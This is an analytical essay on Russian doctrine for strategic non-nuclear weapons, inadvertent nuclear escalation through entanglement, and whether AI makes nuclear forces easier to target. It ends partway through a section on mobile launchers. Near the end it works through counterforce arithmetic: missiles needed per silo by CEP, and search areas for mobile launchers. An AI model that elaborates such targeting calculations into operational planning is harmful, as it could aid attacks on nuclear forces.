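# Strategic non-nuclear weapons, AI and the line between nuclear and conventional war

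## What Russian doctrine means by strategic non-nuclear weapons

Strategic non-nuclear weapons are conventional weapons meant to affect a whole war or state in ways that once required nuclear arms. In Russian usage, the term refers mainly to long-range precision missiles, which can hit a particular command post, airfield or power station hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Since 2014, Russia's official military doctrine has described their role as non-nuclear deterrence, which means preventing or limiting an attack by threatening conventional rather than nuclear force.

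Russian officers argue that such missiles keep a war from turning nuclear because they give the country's leaders a forceful option to use before nuclear weapons. Others, including James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Russian arms control scholar Alexey Arbatov, argue that the same missiles could lead to unintended nuclear use. Artificial intelligence, which armies now use to find targets and guide weapons, may strengthen either argument.

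### Thresholds and first strikes

Both camps are arguing about the nuclear threshold, the point in a conflict at which a state would use nuclear weapons. A higher threshold means later or less likely use. Governments sometimes outline their thresholds publicly. *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons*, by the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, lists four conditions for nuclear use from Russia's 2020 policy: reliable information that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russian territory, the use of weapons of mass destruction against Russia or its allies, an attack that threatens Russia's control over its nuclear arsenal, and a conventional attack that threatens the existence of the state. It adds that the decision almost certainly rests with the Russian leader and does not follow automatically from the list.

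Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces. Strategists call an attack on cities, industry or power supply "countervalue". States guard against counterforce with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. An attacker can take that ability away without destroying every warhead. It only has to leave the victim unable to count on inflicting unacceptable damage in return, as Kaushal and Dolzikova explain in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* (2025), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. American planners in the Cold War put unacceptable damage at 400 warheads delivered on the Soviet Union, and later at 200. A government that doubts its second strike has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons.

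Conventional missiles matter here because accurate ones can now destroy some targets that once required a nuclear warhead. Many are also dual-capable, meaning they can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an opponent who sees one coming may not know which it has.

### From Ogarkov to the 2014 doctrine

The idea dates from the Soviet era. In May 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet General Staff, told the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that new precision weapons were multiplying the power of conventional arms and bringing their effect close to that of weapons of mass destruction. But after the Soviet collapse, Russian planners saw nuclear weapons as the only plausible answer to NATO's conventional superiority. Between 1993 and 2003, Russian military theorists extended nuclear deterrence to cover conventional wars of any size, according to *Russia's Nuclear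 Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine* (Minic, 2025). The military doctrine of 2000 allowed nuclear use against large-scale conventional aggression in situations "critical to the national security" of Russia.

The 2010 doctrine raised that threshold to cases in which the existence of the state was at risk. Analysts disagree about why. Minic points to the modernisation of Russia's conventional forces and to a leadership that worried more about local and hybrid conflicts than about a large war with NATO. Kaushal and Dolzikova doubt that confidence in conventional forces can explain much of the change, because in 2010 the army had barely begun to reform after performing poorly against Georgia, and the Kh-101, one of Russia's main new missiles, was only just entering service in small numbers.

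The 2014 doctrine then defined non-nuclear deterrence as a set of diplomatic, military and technical measures "aimed at preventing aggression against the Russian Federation through non-nuclear means", as quoted in *Russia and strategic non-nuclear deterrence* (Akimenko, 2021), a paper for the London institute Chatham House. This definition is very broad. It states an aim but does not specify which weapons would be used, against which targets or at what point in a war. Akimenko observes that Russia has no separate doctrine for non-nuclear deterrence, and that official and theoretical writings largely leave open which threats would call for a non-nuclear response.

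Russia's leaders have given a few more details. Vladimir Putin wrote in 2012 that nuclear deterrence forces would keep their importance until Russia had precision weapons that could do a comparable job. Sergei Shoigu, as defence minister, said in 2017 that deterrence could in future move gradually "from the nuclear to the non-nuclear plane", and that this should lower international tension. Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, said something similar in 2018, and a year later called improving both nuclear and non-nuclear deterrence an urgent task. In December 2020 Putin put the readiness of the nuclear forces first and precision weapons second, though he called the two equally important. In February 2021 Shoigu said hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, would become the backbone of non-nuclear deterrence.

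Almost all of these statements are in the future tense, and none of the three men said that conventional missiles had already taken over a task from nuclear weapons.

### The missiles

Akimenko surveyed the main systems in 2021. The ranges below are his, and several are official claims or outside estimates.

| Missile | Launched from | Range | Dual-capable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iskander-M | Mobile ground launcher | Officially up to 500 km for the ballistic missile, possibly more | Yes |
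| Kalibr (land-attack version) | Ships and submarines | Up to 2,500 km | Yes |
| Kh-101 | Bombers | Estimates run from 2,500 to 5,500 km | As a family: the Kh-101 is conventional, its twin the Kh-102 is nuclear |
| Kinzhal | MiG-31 fighter | 1,500–2,000 km claimed | Yes |
| Tsirkon | Ships, probably also submarines | Up to 1,000 km claimed | Yes |

Accuracy lets Russia attempt with conventional warheads what would otherwise require nuclear ones. Akimenko cites a circular error probable of five metres for the Iskander and the Kalibr, meaning that half of the missiles fired should land within five metres of the aim point. The Kinzhal, which most analysts take to be an Iskander ballistic missile adapted for aircraft, reaches hypersonic speed but does not sustain it. Akimenko's wider list of non-nuclear deterrents also includes air defences, radar and satellite jammers, and a laser called Peresvet,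 which Russia says can work against satellites.

The "non-nuclear" category consists largely of missiles that can carry nuclear warheads or have a variant that can. Russia has made little effort to resolve this ambiguity. In its 2019 Grom exercise, it fired Iskanders and Kalibrs alongside purely nuclear weapons, and the defence ministry described the participants as "strategic-deterrence forces" without saying which launches, if any, represented conventional strikes. The equivalent exercise in 2020 included neither missile.

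### The officers' case

Anything more specific has to come from *Military Thought* (*Voennaya Mysl*), Russia's leading defence journal, where serving and retired officers argue about doctrine. Their articles are not policy, but some of the writers hold high posts. *Lengthening the bridge* (Massicot, 2021) reviewed the recent debate for the NATO Defense College.

Major General Andrei Sterlin, of the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate, wrote one of these articles in 2019 with Colonels Protasov and Kreidin. They start from the non-nuclear threats posed by American missile defences, long-range conventional strike, and the prospect of new intermediate-range missiles near Russia's borders. They argue that these threats are best countered with non-nuclear weapons, and that long-range missiles let Russia strike without exposing the launcher and its crew.

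The officers assign these weapons tasks according to the size of the war. Russian doctrine distinguishes local wars, which states fight for limited aims inside their own borders, from regional wars and from large-scale wars that draw in the major powers. In a local war, conventional strikes are meant to deter or stop an opponent that has no nuclear arms. In a regional war, they belong to what Russian writers call the pre-nuclear phase, the part of a major war before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. They would hit the most serious conventional threats and, in the officers' phrase, "soften the suddenness" of the move from failed deterrence to weapons of last resort. In a large-scale war, the targets include the ships that carry American missile defences, so that Russian nuclear retaliation could still get through, and fuel and energy plants, where Russia would inflict measured, or "dosed", damage.

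Sterlin and his colleagues want conventional missiles to make it impossible for the nuclear threshold to fall to the level of local wars and armed conflicts. But they write that strategic non-nuclear weapons are "not a rational military-economic alternative to nuclear weapons", because a nuclear warhead does more damage, and more lasting damage, for the money. In the long term, they propose managing nuclear and conventional weapons centrally as one pool, which is close to the opposite of a clean division between the two.

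In 2020, Colonels Evsiukov and Khriapin, of the General Staff academy's strategic studies centre, proposed using the Kinzhal in the pre-nuclear phase against state and military command posts, economic infrastructure, and air and missile defences, and lasers against reconnaissance satellites. Their argument is as much political as technical. A leader may find nuclear use "unacceptable for political, ethical, or other reasons" but still need to halt an enemy's operations, and could order a Kinzhal strike instead. They also list the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon underwater drone among the systems that are supposed to widen Russia's non-nuclear options, even though, as Akimenko points out, Russia describes both as nuclear-armed. Outsiders will therefore also struggle to keep nuclear weapons out of the category.

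General Oleg Salyukov, who commanded the Ground Forces, argued in a 2021 article with Colonel Shigin for giving his service new long-range weapons. They claim that the selective use of these weapons is "comparable in efficiency with ultra-low and even low-power nuclear weapons" and could restore a lost balance with a stronger enemy without crossing the threshold for strategic nuclear use. They would take advantage of the end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which until 2019 barred Russia and the United States from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and they mention a Kalibr fired from land. They also point out that ground launchers would spare Russia's heavy bombers. These carry both the conventional Kh-101 and nuclear cruise missiles, so every bomber lost on a conventional mission shrinks the nuclear force.

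Massicot sums up the officers' aim as lengthening the bridge between the start of a war and first nuclear use, adding steps and time so that the other side has more chances to stop. Kaushal and Dolzikova also describe these missiles as a bridge, but they read Sterlin's article differently. On their reading, the conventional strikes prepare the nuclear threat rather than replace it. Once Russia hits an enemy's civilian infrastructure, that enemy has to retaliate, probably on a scale that changes the character of the war, and a Russian nuclear threat then becomes easier to believe.

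The two readings can both describe what Russian planners want, since an officer can hope that the conventional step works and also value its effect on the next step. They differ on what happens when the conventional step fails. The officers' case depends on the opponent recognizing a damaging strike as limited and backing down, which nothing about the missile guarantees.

### How Western authors use the term

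Western writers have borrowed the phrase and changed its meaning, which causes much misunderstanding. Futter and Zala (2021), in *Strategic non-nuclear weapons and the onset of a Third Nuclear Age*, use it for non-nuclear systems that can compromise an opponent's nuclear forces. Their list includes missile defences, precision missiles, new ways to hunt submarines, anti-satellite weapons, cyberattacks on command systems, and AI-aided tracking. They worry that one side could combine such systems to find the other's nuclear weapons, hit most of them with conventional strikes and shoot down the rest. They judged that a disarming strike by these means alone was not yet feasible in 2021, but that fear of a future breakthrough would still shape decisions.

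*Non-Nuclear Weapons with Strategic Effect*, a 2022 report by Fabian Hoffmann and William Alberque for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), defines these weapons by their effect instead. The agenda for a seminar that IISS hosted in April of that year, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Non-Nuclear Weapons and Strategic Stability in Europe* (2022), takes the same approach. It covers weapons that achieve strategic effects while bypassing the tactical and operational levels of war, and gives as examples a cyberattack that shuts down critical infrastructure, a missile strike on a country's leaders, and an attack in space on nuclear command systems. Under this definition, the target can be nuclear forces but does not have to be.

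Sauer (2024), in *The Potentially Revolutionary Impact of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, prefers the term "strategic conventional weapons" for advanced conventional systems built and deployed for strategic functions. He means missiles, drones and aircraft, and treats cyber and AI as separate technologies.

Two cases show how much these uses of the term differ. A Kalibr missile aimed at a power station fits the Russian usage, Hoffmann and Alberque's, and Sauer's, but it concerns Futter and Zala only if the attack also weakens nuclear forces. A cyberattack that blocks a nuclear launch order is central for Futter and Zala and fits Hoffmann and Alberque's approach, but it is not one of Sauer's conventional weapons and is very different from the missiles that the Russian officers mostly discuss. A Russian general who praises these weapons for keeping the nuclear threshold high and a Western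 scholar who blames them for lowering it may be thinking of different weapons, or of the same missile with a different target.

Sauer also argues that conventional missiles could in time replace nuclear arms altogether, a conclusion the Russian officers reject. He reasons that a threat deters only if the other side believes it, and that a proportionate strike sparing most civilians is a more believable threat than nuclear use, which risks destroying everyone. He cites Hoffmann and Alberque's view that such weapons are "much more usable politically" and do not necessarily invite nuclear retaliation. He answers the objection that more usable weapons would mean more wars by arguing that major wars, such as the one in Ukraine, happen in a nuclear-armed world too, and that without nuclear weapons the damage would at least have a limit. He does not explain how abolition would come about, and he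 accepts that most experts in the nuclear-armed states remain unpersuaded.

Sauer's Russian evidence is weak. He cites Shoigu's 2017 remark and counts Akimenko among those who recommend replacing tactical nuclear weapons with conventional ones. But Akimenko concludes that non-nuclear deterrence "cannot exist independently of nuclear deterrence" and that Russia treats the two as complements.

### Cost and stockpiles

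The main objection to the programme is that Russia does not have enough missiles. Akimenko cites a Swedish estimate that disabling an airfield takes either five nuclear warheads or 35 conventional ones. The Russian theorist Vladimir Slipchenko calculated in 1997 that destroying 300 critical targets in a country would take 9,000 precision missiles, or 30 for each. Kaushal and Dolzikova estimate that Russia's navy and air force had around 1,300 cruise missiles in 2020. That stock would cover 43 targets at Slipchenko's rate or 37 airfields at the Swedish rate, while NATO territory holds hundreds of possible targets.

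Production could do little to ease the shortage of missiles. In 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Akimenko put annual output at a little over 100 Kalibrs, about 50 Iskander-Ms and at most perhaps 50 Tsirkons. Launchers were also short, since Russia had few ships able to fire the Kalibr and each of the main types carried only eight missiles. Russia could link its weapons to the sensors that find targets tolerably well out to about 500 km, but beyond that, especially at sea, Akimenko describes its forces as "heavily armed but in some respects blind".

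The number of missiles Russia needs depends on the task. Kaushal and Dolzikova report a former General Staff officer's estimate that about 500 cruise missiles, combined with layered air defences, might cut the tempo of an enemy air force by about two-thirds. Russia had the means to do this by 2020, but it would use up more than a third of the stock, and temporarily suppressing air bases is a much smaller task than crippling an alliance. Sauer thinks a country needs few hypersonic missiles because they are so hard to intercept. That advantage helps if missile defence is the obstacle, but the Russian analysts Akimenko cites were worried about weak warheads and poor terminal accuracy, which speed alone does not fix.

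Some Russian officers also doubt that non-nuclear threats can prevent a major war. Ponomarev, Poddubny and Polegaev argued in *Military Thought* in 2019 that nobody had ever prevented a regional or global war by threatening non-nuclear retaliation, and that Russia would still have to rely on preventive nuclear threats. A speaker at a Moscow conference in 2020 called nuclear arms "a poor man's weapons" because a simple device and something to deliver it cost far less than a full system of precision missiles, satellites and reconnaissance.

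Scarcity would also affect Russia's choice of targets. Akimenko expects Russia to use a limited arsenal first on countervalue targets such as power and industry, because there are too many military targets to destroy. On Kaushal and Dolzikova's reading, such strikes would provoke the retaliation that makes nuclear use more believable. A small stockpile therefore shortens the pre-nuclear phase and also pushes Russia towards the targets least likely to keep that phase limited.

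Kaushal and Dolzikova found in August 2025 that conventional missiles had a real role in local wars, where nuclear use is politically out of the question, but had not displaced nuclear weapons above that level. Russian planners still rely on nuclear weapons against a large set of targets, and against elusive ones such as the vessels that carry American cruise missiles. More recently, they write, Moscow has come to fear that the United States could combine accurate conventional and nuclear weapons in a counterforce attack, and that better air and missile defences in Europe could defeat a small Russian nuclear strike. Either fear makes limited nuclear use less attractive to Russia and, if a war did reach that point, gives it a reason to start with a larger strike. They stress that none of this is settled and that much depends on what European governments buy.

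In 2021, Massicot reported that Russian leaders had suggested better conventional weapons might raise the nuclear threshold. But according to Minic, Moscow lowered the threshold in November 2024.

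## How a conventional attack could lead to nuclear use by mistake

A declared threshold concerns deliberate nuclear use, but a war could also turn nuclear without anyone intending it. Acton's *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2018) defines inadvertent escalation as an "unintended consequence of authorized military threats and operations". In the typical scenario, one side attacks a radar, satellite or airfield to win a conventional battle, and the other side mistakes this for the start of a nuclear attack.

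Such a misreading is possible because of entanglement, the interaction between nuclear and non-nuclear forces. Acton recounts in a Carnegie Endowment (2019) interview that the American political scientist John Steinbruner used the word to describe how a war between the United States and Russia might escalate. Early-warning radars vital to Russia's nuclear forces would be close to any fighting in Central Europe, so conventional weapons could hit them even in a minor conflict.

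### Forms of entanglement

*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes four forms of entanglement. The most direct is a conventional threat to nuclear weapons, or to the radars, satellites, communication links and command posts that warn and direct nuclear forces. Strategists call these warning and command systems C3I, for command, control, communication and intelligence.

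Missiles and aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons can also cause confusion, as can conventional weapons that look like nuclear ones. China's DF-26 missile, for example, reportedly comes in a single version that takes either warhead. An opponent could mistake a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, or a nuclear weapon for a conventional one, as Acton points out in *Is It a Nuke?* (2020).

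Much C3I equipment is also dual-use, meaning it serves both nuclear and conventional operations. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attack and also trigger defences against conventional ballistic missiles. Finally, nuclear and conventional forces often share bases. Some Russian and American ports host submarines with and without nuclear weapons, and Russia keeps its strategic bombers at the same airfields as other aircraft.

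### The Russian version: "air-space war"

Arbatov, the retired major general Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov wrote the Russian chapter of *Entanglement* (2017), which Acton edited. They start from "air-space war", a concept central to Russian planning that nobody has properly defined. Russia's military doctrine makes warning of an "air-space attack" the most important task of the armed forces without explaining what one is. Aircraft and cruise missiles do not travel through space. Ballistic missiles do, but they have been a threat for more than sixty years, and no defence can stop a massive attack. Air-space defence nevertheless received some 3.4 trillion roubles, about a fifth of the armaments programme that Russia announced in 2011. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov suspect that generals and defence firms welcomed the idea partly because it made the United States their opponent again.

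The scenario is a campaign like NATO's against Yugoslavia in 1999, but aimed at Russia. For days or weeks, the West would bomb Russia with conventional weapons, while Russia shot down what it could and struck back with long-range conventional missiles. Russia is too large to defend everywhere. Sergei Sukhanov, chief designer at Vympel, which develops strategic defence systems, therefore wanted a response large enough to force the enemy to stop but limited enough to avoid escalation. Arbatov and colleagues read this as an argument for limited nuclear use and write that Russian strategists widely accept the logic.

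In this kind of planning, nuclear and conventional operations form a single continuum. The conventional operations are supposed to postpone nuclear use, much as the officers in *Military Thought* hope. Arbatov and his co-authors doubt that a real war would follow this plan, because Western weapons would be hitting nuclear forces and their C3I throughout. An attack on a port or airfield could unintentionally destroy strategic submarines or bombers. A fighter pilot could shoot down a bomber that seemed to be on a conventional mission but had taken off with nuclear weapons to avoid being destroyed on the ground.

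Russian leaders also fear a deliberate disarming strike with conventional missiles. Dmitry Rogozin, then deputy prime minister, said that such a strike could destroy 90 per cent of Russia's strategic forces in several hours. Arbatov and colleagues think this very doubtful, and cite a Russian calculation that destroying a single field of missile silos would take thousands of cruise missiles. They trace the fear to the difficulty of deterring a conventional strike. If Russia answered one with a massive nuclear strike, it would certainly suffer massive nuclear retaliation, so its leaders may doubt that the threat deters anyone.

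A smaller nuclear strike looks more usable. Moscow might respond early to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces by firing a limited number of long-range nuclear weapons, most likely at the American homeland. It might even fire first, to stop American ships and aircraft that seemed to be starting such an attack. Russian experts at institutes linked to the defence ministry describe the opening nuclear strike as "designed not to embitter, but to sober the aggressor". Arbatov and colleagues consider this thinking artificial and dangerous, because it depends on Washington showing restraint after nuclear explosions on its own territory. A Russian leader would give the order deliberately, but could do so after mistaking an American attack on ordinary air bases for an attempt to disarm Russia.

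### Acton's three mechanisms

Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, separates three ways in which a conventional attack could start this process.

Crisis instability, a Cold War concept, arises when a state fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces. For example, the United States might bomb Russian early-warning radars because they also track objects in space and could help Russia attack American satellites. Russia would not know the motive, only that it had lost part of its warning system, which it would expect just before a strike on its missiles. It might disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or issue nuclear threats to make the attacks stop. The United States could interpret those steps as preparations to use nuclear weapons first, and escalate in turn. In extreme circumstances, Russia might carry out a limited nuclear strike to frighten the United States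 into backing down.

This mechanism applies to Russia and China, which both worry that American conventional weapons could destroy much of their nuclear force and that missile defences could intercept the rest. Acton observes that governments tend to be pessimistic about whether their own arsenals would survive. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but foreign officials doubt that the pledge would hold under attack. Even a defensive dispersal of Chinese missiles could alarm Washington. The United States currently has little reason to fear that either country could disarm it.

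The United States could mistake a Russian or Chinese conventional attack for preparation for a nuclear one, a risk known as misinterpreted warning. For example, Russia might destroy American early-warning satellites so that its conventional ballistic missiles can get through regional missile defences. Because those satellites also help defend the American homeland against a small nuclear strike, Washington might conclude that such a strike was coming. American leaders could make this mistake even if they were fully confident that their own nuclear forces would survive.

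The damage-limitation window also concerns the United States. If a war turned nuclear, American forces would try to destroy the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons before launch and intercept any that were launched. Finding mobile missiles in time takes sophisticated C3I, much of it dual-use. If Russia or China began destroying that equipment to gain an advantage in the conventional war, American leaders might fear losing the ability to limit damage before they needed it. Acton and colleagues suggest that Washington might then attack anti-satellite weapons deep inside enemy territory, or threaten nuclear use. In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, the United States had already threatened a possible nuclear response to attacks on C3I.

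Acton later added a preface to clarify that he does not think the United States could eliminate Russia's or China's second-strike capability, and that he expects attempts at damage limitation would almost certainly fail. But the United States plans for such attempts, and political leaders in a large war might be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not know how unlikely it is to work.

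### Why the risk is rising, and what governments could do

In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) uses "incidental attack" to mean a strike on dual-use C3I that is meant to hamper conventional operations but also weakens nuclear command. Four developments make such attacks more likely or more harmful. Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons and precision missiles pose a growing threat to C3I. The United States, and probably Russia and China, rely increasingly on dual-use equipment. Cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American system with fewer backups. All three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on C3I.

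New weapons can also give an attacker new reasons to strike. Boost-glide weapons, which a rocket accelerates before they glide to their target at hypersonic speed, are largely invisible to ground-based warning radars, so satellites would probably be the best way to detect their launch. If the United States deployed conventional gliders, Russian satellites that may have had no previous role in conventional war would become useful in one, and the United States would have a reason to destroy them. According to Arbatov and colleagues, losing those satellites might lead Russia to begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles. Under standard procedures, Russia would probably not launch the missiles until ground radars confirmed an attack or an attacker destroyed the radars.

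Acton wants governments to start with measures they can take alone, since relations are too poor for much else. A senior official could be responsible for making commanders and war planners aware of the problem, and states could make their C3I more resistant to attack. Some measures involve trade-offs. Acton notes that NATO has only a limited force in and around the Baltic states, so in a war the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at C3I, to buy time for reinforcements. A larger force there would reduce the need for those strikes, but Russia would find it provocative.

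For later negotiations, Acton and colleagues propose counting intercontinental gliders under a US-Russian arms treaty and banning dedicated anti-satellite weapons. They also want each side to give notice before it masses cruise-missile ships or aircraft within range of the other's strategic targets. A War on the Rocks article argues that the United States should stop targeting nuclear forces and their command systems, because such strikes would not meaningfully limit the damage it suffered in a nuclear war. The United States would then have no damage-limitation window to worry about.

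Governments could also separate their nuclear and conventional forces. According to Arbatov and his co-authors, Russia mixes them for economic and administrative reasons and would find separation expensive. China has discovered that mixing its nuclear and conventional missiles may deter American attacks, and it is reluctant to separate them, although it did not originally mix them to protect the conventional ones.

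### Kroenig and Massa's reply

Kroenig and Massa argue in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (Atlantic Council, 2021) that the danger is exaggerated. They mainly dispute the belief that a state will use its nuclear weapons rather than lose them. A government that fears a disarming strike can instead negotiate, surrender, retaliate conventionally, send submarines to sea or move its mobile missiles. Launching a nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate is almost always worse, since it invites the strike that the government was trying to avoid. A limited nuclear strike would not help a state with a vulnerable arsenal either. One or two nuclear explosions put pressure on an opponent mainly because more could follow, and a state about to lose its weapons cannot make that threat convincingly.

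They also doubt that the defender would have time to act. A bomber flying at 1,000 km an hour and detected 100 km away would arrive in six minutes. The defender would have to identify the aircraft, reach its leaders, get a decision and launch in that time. Stealthy American aircraft might give no warning.

The historical record, though limited, supports their view. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American bombers of types that could carry nuclear weapons while American leaders were making nuclear threats, and Moscow did not treat the raids as the start of a nuclear attack. In 1991 the United States used dual-capable B-52 bombers and Tomahawk missiles against Iraq in a war that wrecked the Iraqi command system, yet Saddam Hussein did not use chemical weapons. India used the Mirage 2000, the mainstay of its airborne nuclear force, against Pakistani forces in 1999 and in later clashes,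 and neither country responded with nuclear weapons.

Kroenig and Massa also argue that entanglement can make nuclear war less likely. Every dual-capable missile is one more target for an enemy trying to disarm its opponent, which makes a first strike harder. A state whose nuclear forces are eroding may sue for peace. Leaders who believe that attacking dual-use systems could start a nuclear war may avoid attacking them. Kroenig and Massa therefore advise Washington to keep using its own dual-capable weapons and to tell its adversaries that it will attack theirs in a major war.

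Kroenig and Massa's reply is strongest against the argument about crisis instability, at least where a weak state is expected to fire because it is about to lose everything. It applies less well to Russia, because they accept that a state with a survivable arsenal, such as Russia, can credibly threaten limited nuclear war, and Arbatov and colleagues expect a limited strike from Moscow. Acton, Li and Zhao think Washington could misread some of the safer options that Kroenig and Massa list, such as putting bombers on alert and making veiled nuclear threats. Kroenig and Massa also concede that alerts, or giving lower commanders authority to launch, could plausibly raise the risk of an accident.

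Kroenig and Massa have only a partial answer to the risk of misinterpreted warning. They find it hard to imagine an American president ordering a nuclear strike because Russian bombers had flown near the United States. That is reasonable, but a bomber patrol leaves American warning satellites working, whereas Acton's scenario begins with their destruction. Acton expects the first responses to be threats and conventional strikes, which are much easier to imagine than an immediate nuclear launch. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that nuclear powers have never fought a large war with each other, and that there is no comparable case of a blinding attack on a nuclear-armed state's command system. Attacks on Russian radars and bombers during the war in Ukraine have since come closer to such an attack.

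Kroenig and Massa do not address the damage-limitation window, in which the United States acts to preserve a military option rather than to save its arsenal. Their claim that entanglement deters attack is also hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, because entanglement deters leaders only if they believe it is dangerous, and Kroenig and Massa are trying to persuade them that it is not.

### Missiles near Russia's northern bases

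States without nuclear weapons are now buying missiles that can reach nuclear forces. *Small State Conventional Long-Range Strike Arsenals and Strategic Stability in Europe* (Hoffmann, 2026) examines Finland, Norway and Sweden, and sorts the possible uses of long-range conventional missiles into four mission sets. A state can use the missiles independently or in a joint operation, and in either case it can aim to influence the conventional or the nuclear side of a conflict.

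All three countries have invested in advanced missiles, but Hoffmann finds that they have only a limited ability to carry out the full range of missions. The missiles still produce an "intense threat perception" because their functions overlap. Even a small arsenal can therefore affect stability, more through what others believe its owner intends or could attempt than through what it can do.

In an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Wilfred Wan and Gitte du Plessis note that Russia's strategic bomber base at Olenya is 150 km from the Finnish border, and that Russia keeps ballistic missile submarines on the nearby Kola Peninsula. Finland announced in 2024 that it was buying the JASSM-ER, an American air-launched cruise missile. Wan and du Plessis warn that such weapons could affect Russian calculations even if the Nordic states never intend to aim them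 at nuclear sites.

Hoffmann's finding supports one part of Acton's argument, that a state can feel threatened by forces that could not disarm it. It does not show that a frightened government would then use nuclear weapons, which is the step Kroenig and Massa doubt most. Russia also has some grounds for confidence, since SIPRI (2026) reports that the survival of strategic submarines does not appear to be a concern for the foreseeable future.

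## Whether AI makes nuclear forces easier to find and destroy

A nuclear-armed state can rely on its second strike as long as no opponent can find its weapons and destroy nearly all of them before it launches any. Artificial intelligence could help an attacker find targets, hit them, or decide quickly what to do next. These are separate problems, and solving one may help little without the others, since even perfect guidance is useless against a launcher the attacker hasn't found.

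### What Russian officers expect from AI

Two retired Russian colonels, Vokin and Makarov, think AI could make nuclear use unnecessary. In *Military Thought* in August 2020, they proposed "distance cybernetic weapons", which Massicot describes as a blend of missile technology, aviation, robotics and electronics. An AI-guided carrier would fly very long distances, recognise targets and switch to better ones in flight. It might deliver combat robots instead of a bomb.

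The idea addresses two weaknesses of ballistic missiles. They suit fixed targets with known coordinates, such as bases and power stations, and their predictable paths give missile defences a chance to intercept them. A winged carrier that could search and manoeuvre could pursue moving targets and would be harder to stop. The colonels conclude that such weapons might be so effective that "it will not be necessary to use nuclear weapons".

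Massicot reports no prototype, test or calculation to support this. Vokin and Makarov also want their weapons to hunt submarines and mobile ground forces. Weapons able to do that could probably hunt missile submarines and mobile nuclear launchers too. If an opponent had them, they would create the fear of a disarming strike that Arbatov and Acton warn about.

Massicot, citing a 2018 report by the state news agency TASS, writes that Russian officials including Gerasimov have also said AI will make reconnaissance and strike 2.5 times as efficient and double the accuracy of Russian attacks. She gives no baseline, trial or definition of efficiency, so the figures amount to a forecast. They are still useful for working out what gains of that size would mean.

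### Hitting a missile silo

Silos do not move, so an attacker who knows where they are only has to hit them. The Carnegie chapter by Arbatov and colleagues cites a calculation, published in 2015 by the Russian analysts Dmitry Akhmerov, Yevgeny Akhmerov and Marat Valeev, of how many missiles an attacker would need to be 95 per cent certain of hitting one silo at Tatishchevo. The base has about 90 silos, which cruise missiles could reach from the Black Sea. The number needed depends on the missiles' accuracy, measured by circular error probable (CEP).

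| CEP | Missiles per silo | Missiles for 90 silos |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 35 | 3,150 |
| 5 m | 14 | 1,260 |
| 2.5 m (extrapolated) | about 4 | about 360 |

The number of missiles needed to destroy a silo rises with the square of the circular error probable (CEP). Doubling the CEP spreads the missiles over four times the area, so the attacker needs four times as many.

The exact rule assumes that misses scatter evenly around the aim point in a bell-shaped pattern. If a missile must land within a distance R to count as a hit, its chance of missing is 0.5 raised to the power (R/CEP)². The chance that n missiles all miss is that figure raised to the power n. For that chance to be 5 per cent, n must be 4.3 × (CEP/R)². Both Russian figures imply an R of about 2.8 metres, which is in effect a direct hit.

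AI could plausibly reduce the CEP. A missile that compares its camera images with stored ones can correct its aim in the last seconds of flight and depends less on satellite signals that a defender can jam. If AI halved the CEP from 5 metres to 2.5, as Gerasimov's forecast would imply, the attacker would need only about 360 missiles for Tatishchevo. The United States has four submarines that carry 154 Tomahawk cruise missiles each, so three of them could carry enough.

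That total is less alarming than it sounds. A 95 per cent chance of hitting each silo still leaves four or five of the 90 unhit on average, and only about a 1 per cent chance of hitting them all. The attacker would need about nine missiles per silo, or 810 in total, to be 95 per cent certain of hitting every one, even at 2.5 metres. Most of Russia's silo-based missiles carry several warheads, so even a few surviving silos would matter a great deal.

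The calculation also assumes that every missile arrives and that every hit destroys the silo. Russia could jam the missiles' guidance and shoot some of them down with short-range air defences. If it stopped half, the attacker would need twice as many missiles. Conventional warheads might not destroy a hardened silo with the first hit, although Galileo's *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* cites research suggesting that repeated strikes could disable one. The attacker would have to check the damage and strike again.

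Time is an even bigger obstacle. Arbatov and colleagues estimate that cruise missiles launched from forward positions would fly for two to two and a half hours, and Russia would probably notice the ships and aircraft gathering beforehand. In a large nuclear war, Russia mainly plans to launch its missiles while an attack is under way. Better guidance does not shorten the flight or hide the preparations. Hypersonic gliders launched from the United States could arrive in 40 to 60 minutes, but Arbatov and colleagues question whether they would be accurate enough to destroy silos with conventional warheads.

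Better accuracy would help the Russian officers' plans much less. A missile with a CEP of 5 metres already lands on the airfield or power station it is aimed at. Against such targets, Russia has too few missiles, and each does limited damage. AI guidance therefore helps most against small, hardened targets, many of which are nuclear.

### Finding a mobile launcher

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which leave their garrisons in a crisis. Suppose a satellite photographs a truck that can travel at 40 km an hour in any direction. After half an hour, the truck could be anywhere within 20 km, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After an hour, it could be anywhere within 40 km, an area of about 5,030 square kilometres. The search area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting, so halving that time cuts the area to a quarter.

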